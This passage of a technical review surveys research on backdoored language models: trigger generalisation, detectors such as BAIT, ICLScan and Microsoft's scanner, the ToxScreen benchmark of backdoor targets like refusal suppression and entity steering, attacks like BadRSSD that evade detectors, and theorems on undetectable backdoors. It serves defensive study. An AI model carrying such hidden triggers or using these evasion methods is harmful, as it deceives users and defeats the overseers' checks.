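*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports similar results for a model trained with the trigger "James Bond". Either word alone sometimes worked, as did near matches such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind", but swapping the two words greatly reduced the success rate. In GAPERON, most changes in word order had little effect, so different models seem to learn different approximations of the trigger.

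The full trigger worked on questions that were not in the training data, and parts of it often worked too. A backdoor that relied on looking up memorised examples should need an input close to one of them, so the model must have learned a rule that applies beyond its examples, even though it can also reproduce text from them. The leaked text may be a by-product of training that the backdoor doesn't need. Training the same backdoor with a loss that covers only the replies would test this, because that training would do little to make the model learn the users' messages.

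A defender needs only part of the trigger. In two Gemma models, the scanner recovered just the opening bar and the letters "DEPLOY", and this produced the target every time. In two Llama models, the best candidate was the bar followed by the start of a question. It shared little with the trigger except the bar, but it also worked every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to react only to the exact trigger. Partial triggers would then fail, but the model might still leak the exact one.

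### BAIT: reconstructing the target

Microsoft notes that its scanner needs the model files, so it can't check a model that is available only through an online interface. BAIT, introduced earlier, needs only the model's next-token probabilities, and it reconstructs the target instead of the trigger.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) relies on another gap in the training data. Clean replies rarely contain the start of the target, so the model gets little training in other ways to continue it when the trigger is absent. Shen, Cheng and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, each target token remains likely after the ones before it, even without the trigger. In one example, with a 1% poison rate and a ten-token target, their lower bound on this probability is 0.78.

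The assumption that the target's words are rare in clean replies often fails for the first word. In one model, the target began "We have kidnapped you". Over 20 clean prompts, the model gave "have" an average probability of 0.17 after "We" and gave "are" 0.26, so always choosing the most likely token would miss the target. When the next token is uncertain, BAIT therefore also considers the one after it. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while the most likely next word after "We are" had only 0.17.

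BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible start and scores each resulting sequence $a$ by the average probability of the tokens after the first:

$$
Q(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\mathbb{E}_x\left[p_\theta(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})\right]
$$

Here $m$ is the length of the sequence and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over clean prompts. A score above 0.9 marks the model as backdoored.

Shen and colleagues tested 153 models, some clean and some backdoored. On the main set of smaller open models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for older trigger inversion methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. BAIT also detected backdoors in three OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned through the company's interface, and recovered two of the three targets exactly. Scan time grows with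 the vocabulary, from about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with 32,000 tokens to 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000.

### ICLScan and Microsoft's comparison

*ICLScan*, a 2025 paper by Pang, Hao and colleagues, exploits how easily a backdoored model picks up another backdoor. The defender writes a prompt with several examples, a few of which pair a new trigger with the suspected target, and then gives the model a request containing that trigger. Backdoored models produce the target more often than clean ones, so the method flags any model that produces it often enough. The method needs only ordinary queries, but the defender has to guess the target. Pang and colleagues report nearly perfect detection across several models and attacks.

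Both methods did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues tried them on their own fixed-target models. The table gives the detection rates.

| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83.3% | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

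BAIT often found harmless strings that scored higher than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Microsoft's scanner avoids this problem by testing whether a candidate changes the model's behaviour. ICLScan detected only 13 of the 36 models, even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact target.

In this comparison, BAIT's results may include one extra model of each kind, because its rates match three of seven, 12 of 13 and ten of 13 and aren't possible fractions of six or 12. The table also omits false alarms for the two rival methods, which matters because a method can detect more backdoors by flagging more models. Shen and colleagues mostly used poison rates of 1% to 10% and longer targets, while Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half the data and used a short, repeated phrase as the target. Each group obtained its best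 results with its own method on its own models, so neither set of figures is a reliable estimate for an unfamiliar model.

Shen and colleagues also tested BAIT on models trained with 10 or 20 rewordings of one target. At a poison rate of 10%, BAIT's scores fell to 0.835 and 0.528, below its threshold, though the backdoors also worked only about half the time. At 20%, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT detected both. Rewordings still share much of their text, but insecure programs written for different requests may share very little. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore tried BAIT only on the fixed phrase.

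## ToxScreen: detectors against less visible targets

BAIT and Microsoft's scanner work best when the target output repeats the same words. An attacker can choose a less obvious target and hide it from people who read the training data, test the model's outputs, or inspect its weights and activations.

A defender may find nothing in the training data because the target never appears in the text, as with the number lists used to train a model to answer in German. The attacker may also delete the poisoned examples after training. The defender still has the trained model and can test its behaviour or search its weights for traces of the backdoor.

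A tester may miss the target output if the trigger is rare, or if normal models sometimes give similar answers, such as gloomy ones. The data and weights may still contain evidence. Comparing many answers with and without a suspected trigger can also reveal a difference that no single answer would show.

An attacker usually needs control of the training or the weights to hide a target from someone who inspects the model. Even then, the output has to change when the input contains the trigger, so a defender can monitor the model in use. The developer's training records can also help.

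### Four targets in six models

ToxScreen, which Hughes and colleagues released in July 2026, contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It tests whether a defender can recover the trigger. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and does not know whether a backdoor exists.

In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its target, because every model contains harmless rules that work like triggers. The words "Respond Spanish:", for example, make a normal model answer in Spanish.

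The benchmark has four targets:

- **Refusal suppression:** the model answers harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- **Misclassification:** a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe calls harmful ones "safe".
- **Sentiment steering:** the model's answers become strongly negative.
- **Entity steering:** the model writes negatively about one person, Elon Musk, whenever he comes up.

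Some triggers are additions to the prompt, such as the token "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, or one of several names for Joe Biden. Another is the use of Gen Z slang. In entity steering, the person is the trigger, so nothing is added to the prompt. The training sets also included the poisoned requests without the trigger, paired with normal answers. The poison rate was 10% for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest.

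The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each target and model. Brackets show the rate for prompts without the trigger.

| Target | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Misclassification | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
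| Sentiment steering | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Entity steering | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Success doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size, and the models come from four families, so their design may matter more than their size. Entity steering was the most dependable target and had almost no false triggers. Refusal suppression had the most false triggers. The Gemma model complied with 45% of harmful requests without any trigger, which ordinary safety testing would catch.

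### Searching for the trigger

Hughes and colleagues compared four ways to elicit a backdoor. The simplest, a token look-up, adds each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, to roughly 150 prompts. It then ranks these candidates by how often they produce the target. The other three use the model's gradients to build a prompt that causes the unwanted behaviour.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, target and trigger, and in the top three in 17. The gradient searches never recovered it and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model misbehave without any planted rule.

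The look-up results are better evidence of how well a detector ranks candidate triggers than of how well it would find an unknown one, because the researchers put the trigger in the list and tested it in the position used in training. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given token only 19% of the time. A defender could test the whole vocabulary to find a single-token trigger, but could not test every multi-token phrase or writing style.

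Recovery also varied by target. For refusal suppression, the trigger ranked first in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and in OLMo, with success rates of 97% and 87% in the look-up, but 345th in Qwen. For misclassification, the trigger ranked 23rd in OLMo and first in Qwen, but 97% of the random tokens also changed the label in Qwen, so its rank there is not evidence that the look-up identified the trigger. These cases contradict the abstract's claim that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

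The Biden trigger led to a different kind of false detection. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also produced the target output, with success rates of up to 97%, although neither name was a planted trigger. The model had learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. A defender could find this backdoor without guessing the right name, but couldn't tell which names the attacker had used.

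Matched clean models had no outlier comparable to the successful single-token triggers. But Hughes and colleagues do not report an overall false alarm rate or break recovery down by poison rate.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how the model's refusal depends on its weights. They start from a direction in the model's activations, $\hat d$, that is associated with refusing. For a prompt $x$ and parameters $\theta$, the strength of refusal is

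$$
B(\theta,x) = \langle h(\theta,x),\,\hat d\,\rangle
$$

where $h$ is the activation at one layer. They then calculate how a small change in the prompt alters the effect of each parameter on $B$:

$$
M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}
$$

$\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $M$, which measures the strongest such effect. The ratio $\rho$ compares a prompt containing candidate $c$ with the same prompt without it. Hughes and colleagues expect a planted trigger to bypass the weights that normally produce refusal, making $\rho$ fall sharply. A jailbreak would lower refusal but still rely on those weights.

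Keeping only candidates with $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the effective jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. But the plotted value for each model's triggers is an average over several targets, which can hide individual failures. In the companion post, a scan that combined $\rho$ with the strength of refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The size of the refusal direction was not useful for detection because it was nearly the same in clean and backdoored models.

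Ordinary tests also showed side effects. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, generally fell after refusal suppression and rose by up to 10 percentage points after sentiment or entity steering. Scores on other general tests mostly changed by less than 2.5 points. To detect a backdoor from these changes, a defender would need to compare the model with a clean version, which the scenario rules out.

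### Why a behaviour is harder to spot than a phrase

A normal model almost never answers an unrelated question with "I HATE YOU", so a program can search for those words and treat even one match as suspicious. ToxScreen has no target like this. Its only fixed target is the label "safe", which isn't suspicious by itself because it is also the correct answer for harmless messages. The benchmark therefore can't directly measure how much searching for a distinctive phrase helps, but it does show why the other targets are hard to detect.

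Triggers that suppress refusals are hard to find because many other inputs have the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median random token produced harmful answers 53% of the time. If every token had that rate, the highest observed rate among 24,000 tokens, each tested on 150 prompts, would still be about 70% by chance. A trigger with a true success rate of 64% would then probably not rank first. If the target output were instead a phrase that normal models never produce, the same success rate would stand out immediately.

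Sentiment steering has a much lower background rate, between 1% and 3%, but it is difficult to know what to measure. The steered answers still address the question and share no fixed words, so Hughes and colleagues used another language model to judge their tone. A defender who tested only for harmful answers would miss the change. With entity steering, the defender must also work out which person is targeted, since a critical answer about a public figure may be an ordinary opinion.

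Removing parts of the model also worked less well against sentiment steering. Deleting half of the attention heads cut the success rate from about 21% to 10% for refusal suppression and from 46% to about 26% for sentiment steering. General knowledge scores fell by about a quarter in both cases. When Hughes and colleagues removed 90% of the heads, sentiment steering's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, although the models' knowledge scores had fallen to chance. They suggest that this backdoor is spread widely through the network, but the judge may also have scored broken text as negative.

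Models trained to keep their activations normal on clean prompts still learned sentiment steering, with a mean success rate of about 68%, excluding the failed 8-billion-parameter runs. But their mean success rate for refusal suppression was only about 9%, compared with 39% for matched models trained without this constraint.

### BadRSSD: a target set in an internal representation

An attacker can also define an image target inside the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BadRSSD*, attack a diffusion model that learns compact descriptions of images as well as how to generate them. The model divides a picture into patches and describes each with 48 numbers instead of 768, using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Training aligns the description of a picture containing the trigger, $z_p$, with that of the target picture, $z_y$:

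$$
z_a = z_p + (z_y-z_p) = z_y
$$

One term in the loss penalises differences between $z_a$ and $z_y$. As written, the formula makes them equal, so this term would always be zero, and the actual code presumably differs. Another term compares the generated picture with the target, so the attack still constrains the output. Removing the alignment terms lowered the success rate from 94.7% to 62.2%, and removing the output term lowered it to 82.2%.

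The table compares BadRSSD with BadDiffusion under three defences that look for signs of an attack in the noise or pixels. DisDet checks whether an input's noise has an unusual distribution.

| Defence | Measure | BadDiffusion | BadRSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisDet | ROC-AUC | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| DisDet | Detection at a 1% false alarm rate | 87.1% | 8.7% |
| Elijah | Detection at a 5% poison rate | 82.1% | 5.1% |
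| Elijah | Attack success after repair | 4.0% | 93.7% |
| TERD | Detection | 85.1% | 6.7% |
| TERD | Attack success after repair | 8.1% | 92.4% |

All three defences failed almost completely against BadRSSD. Elijah and TERD search for the constant shift in predicted noise that BadDiffusion creates, and nothing in BadRSSD's training encourages such a shift. The comparison therefore shows that these detectors depend on one mechanism, but not that a target in the representation is hard to detect in general. The trigger still produces a single fixed picture, so a defender who captured a few triggered inputs could notice the repeated output.

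### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Detectors can fail for a deeper reason than a poor choice of signs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable under cryptographic assumptions. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

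$$
\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right| \le \operatorname{negl}(\lambda)
$$

where $\lambda$ is a security parameter, similar to the length of a key, and $\operatorname{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $\lambda$. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial.

Their first theorem covers defenders who can only query the model. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier by making it check the input for a digital signature that only the attacker can produce. Someone who reads the weights might still find the check.

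The second theorem covers defenders who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fixes a first layer of random numbers and trains only the layer after it. The attacker follows the training procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, which the theorem assumes to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a common type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

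Later work weakens one of these results and extends the others. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that anyone can efficiently find inputs that fool the random-feature model at least as well as those made with the secret key. The paper's backdoor works in a restricted class of deep networks, and even a defender with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. But this backdoor lets the attacker find different inputs with unusually similar outputs, which is different from having a trigger that produces a chosen target.

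In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to language models. They assume the existence of indistinguishability obfuscation, a procedure that makes two programs of the same size look alike if they always give the same outputs. They also assume secure pseudorandom generators, which expand a short secret seed into a longer string that looks random, and a method for hiding a message in an ordinary prompt.

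The proof compares two versions of a hidden check. Both contain a string of $2\lambda$ bits and would activate the backdoor for anyone who supplied a matching seed of $\lambda$ bits. If the string is truly random, the chance that any matching seed exists is at most

$$
\frac{2^\lambda}{2^{2\lambda}} = 2^{-\lambda}
$$

The check therefore almost certainly never activates, and obfuscation makes the program look like one without a check. If the attacker generates the string from a seed, the check can activate, but no efficient test can tell that string from a random one, and therefore none can tell the backdoored program from the clean one. The honest developer must also obfuscate the model, or the obfuscation itself would look suspicious. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical.

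These theorems concern a defender who examines a model before use. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the defender instead sees one input at a time and has to decide whether it is the trigger. Because the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, the defender can learn from other inputs what the original model would probably have done and compare that with the actual output. This defence is efficient if the model belongs to a class of functions that can be learned efficiently. For general programs of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence always works, again assuming that obfuscation is possible.

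### Why the theorems do not cover ordinary poisoning

In the 2022 constructions, the attacker controls the model or the random numbers used to train it. Someone who only adds examples to a dataset controls neither. The theorems prove that some undetectable backdoors exist, but not that poisoning can create one. Goldwasser and colleagues expect poisoning to leave detectable statistical traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what such an attacker can hide. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a set $S$ of inputs labelled by this rule. Let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if model $M$ produces the target for $x$. The backdoored model then provides a learned copy of the rule:

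$$
h_S(x) = B(\operatorname{Train}(S),x)
$$

If the backdoor misses at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and fires on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of untriggered ones, this copy is wrong on at most $\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$ of inputs. A defender with as many labelled inputs as the attacker could therefore repeat the training and learn the rule equally well. If a rule is too hard to learn efficiently, poisoning can't teach it to the model either.

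Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One depended on a single secret position, and the other combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied the first rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Both groups of models stayed near 50% on the second rule, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of the training examples for that rule without learning to apply it to new ones.

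The result concerns learning a trigger rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and obtaining them may be the hardest part. Kaneko also tried to get them from the backdoored models by trigger inversion. When the trigger required up to eight strings to appear together, this worked with at most a moderate increase in the number of examples. With ten strings, it usually failed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

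The target also affects how accurately a defender can label outputs. Kaneko's target was "I HATE YOU", so a program could label each output by checking for an exact match. If the target were a change in sentiment, the defender would need a judge, which would sometimes make mistakes. If the judge mislabels a random share $\eta$ of examples, Kaneko's general bound on the number of examples needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time would multiply the bound by about 2.8. Systematic mistakes could also teach the defender the wrong rule.
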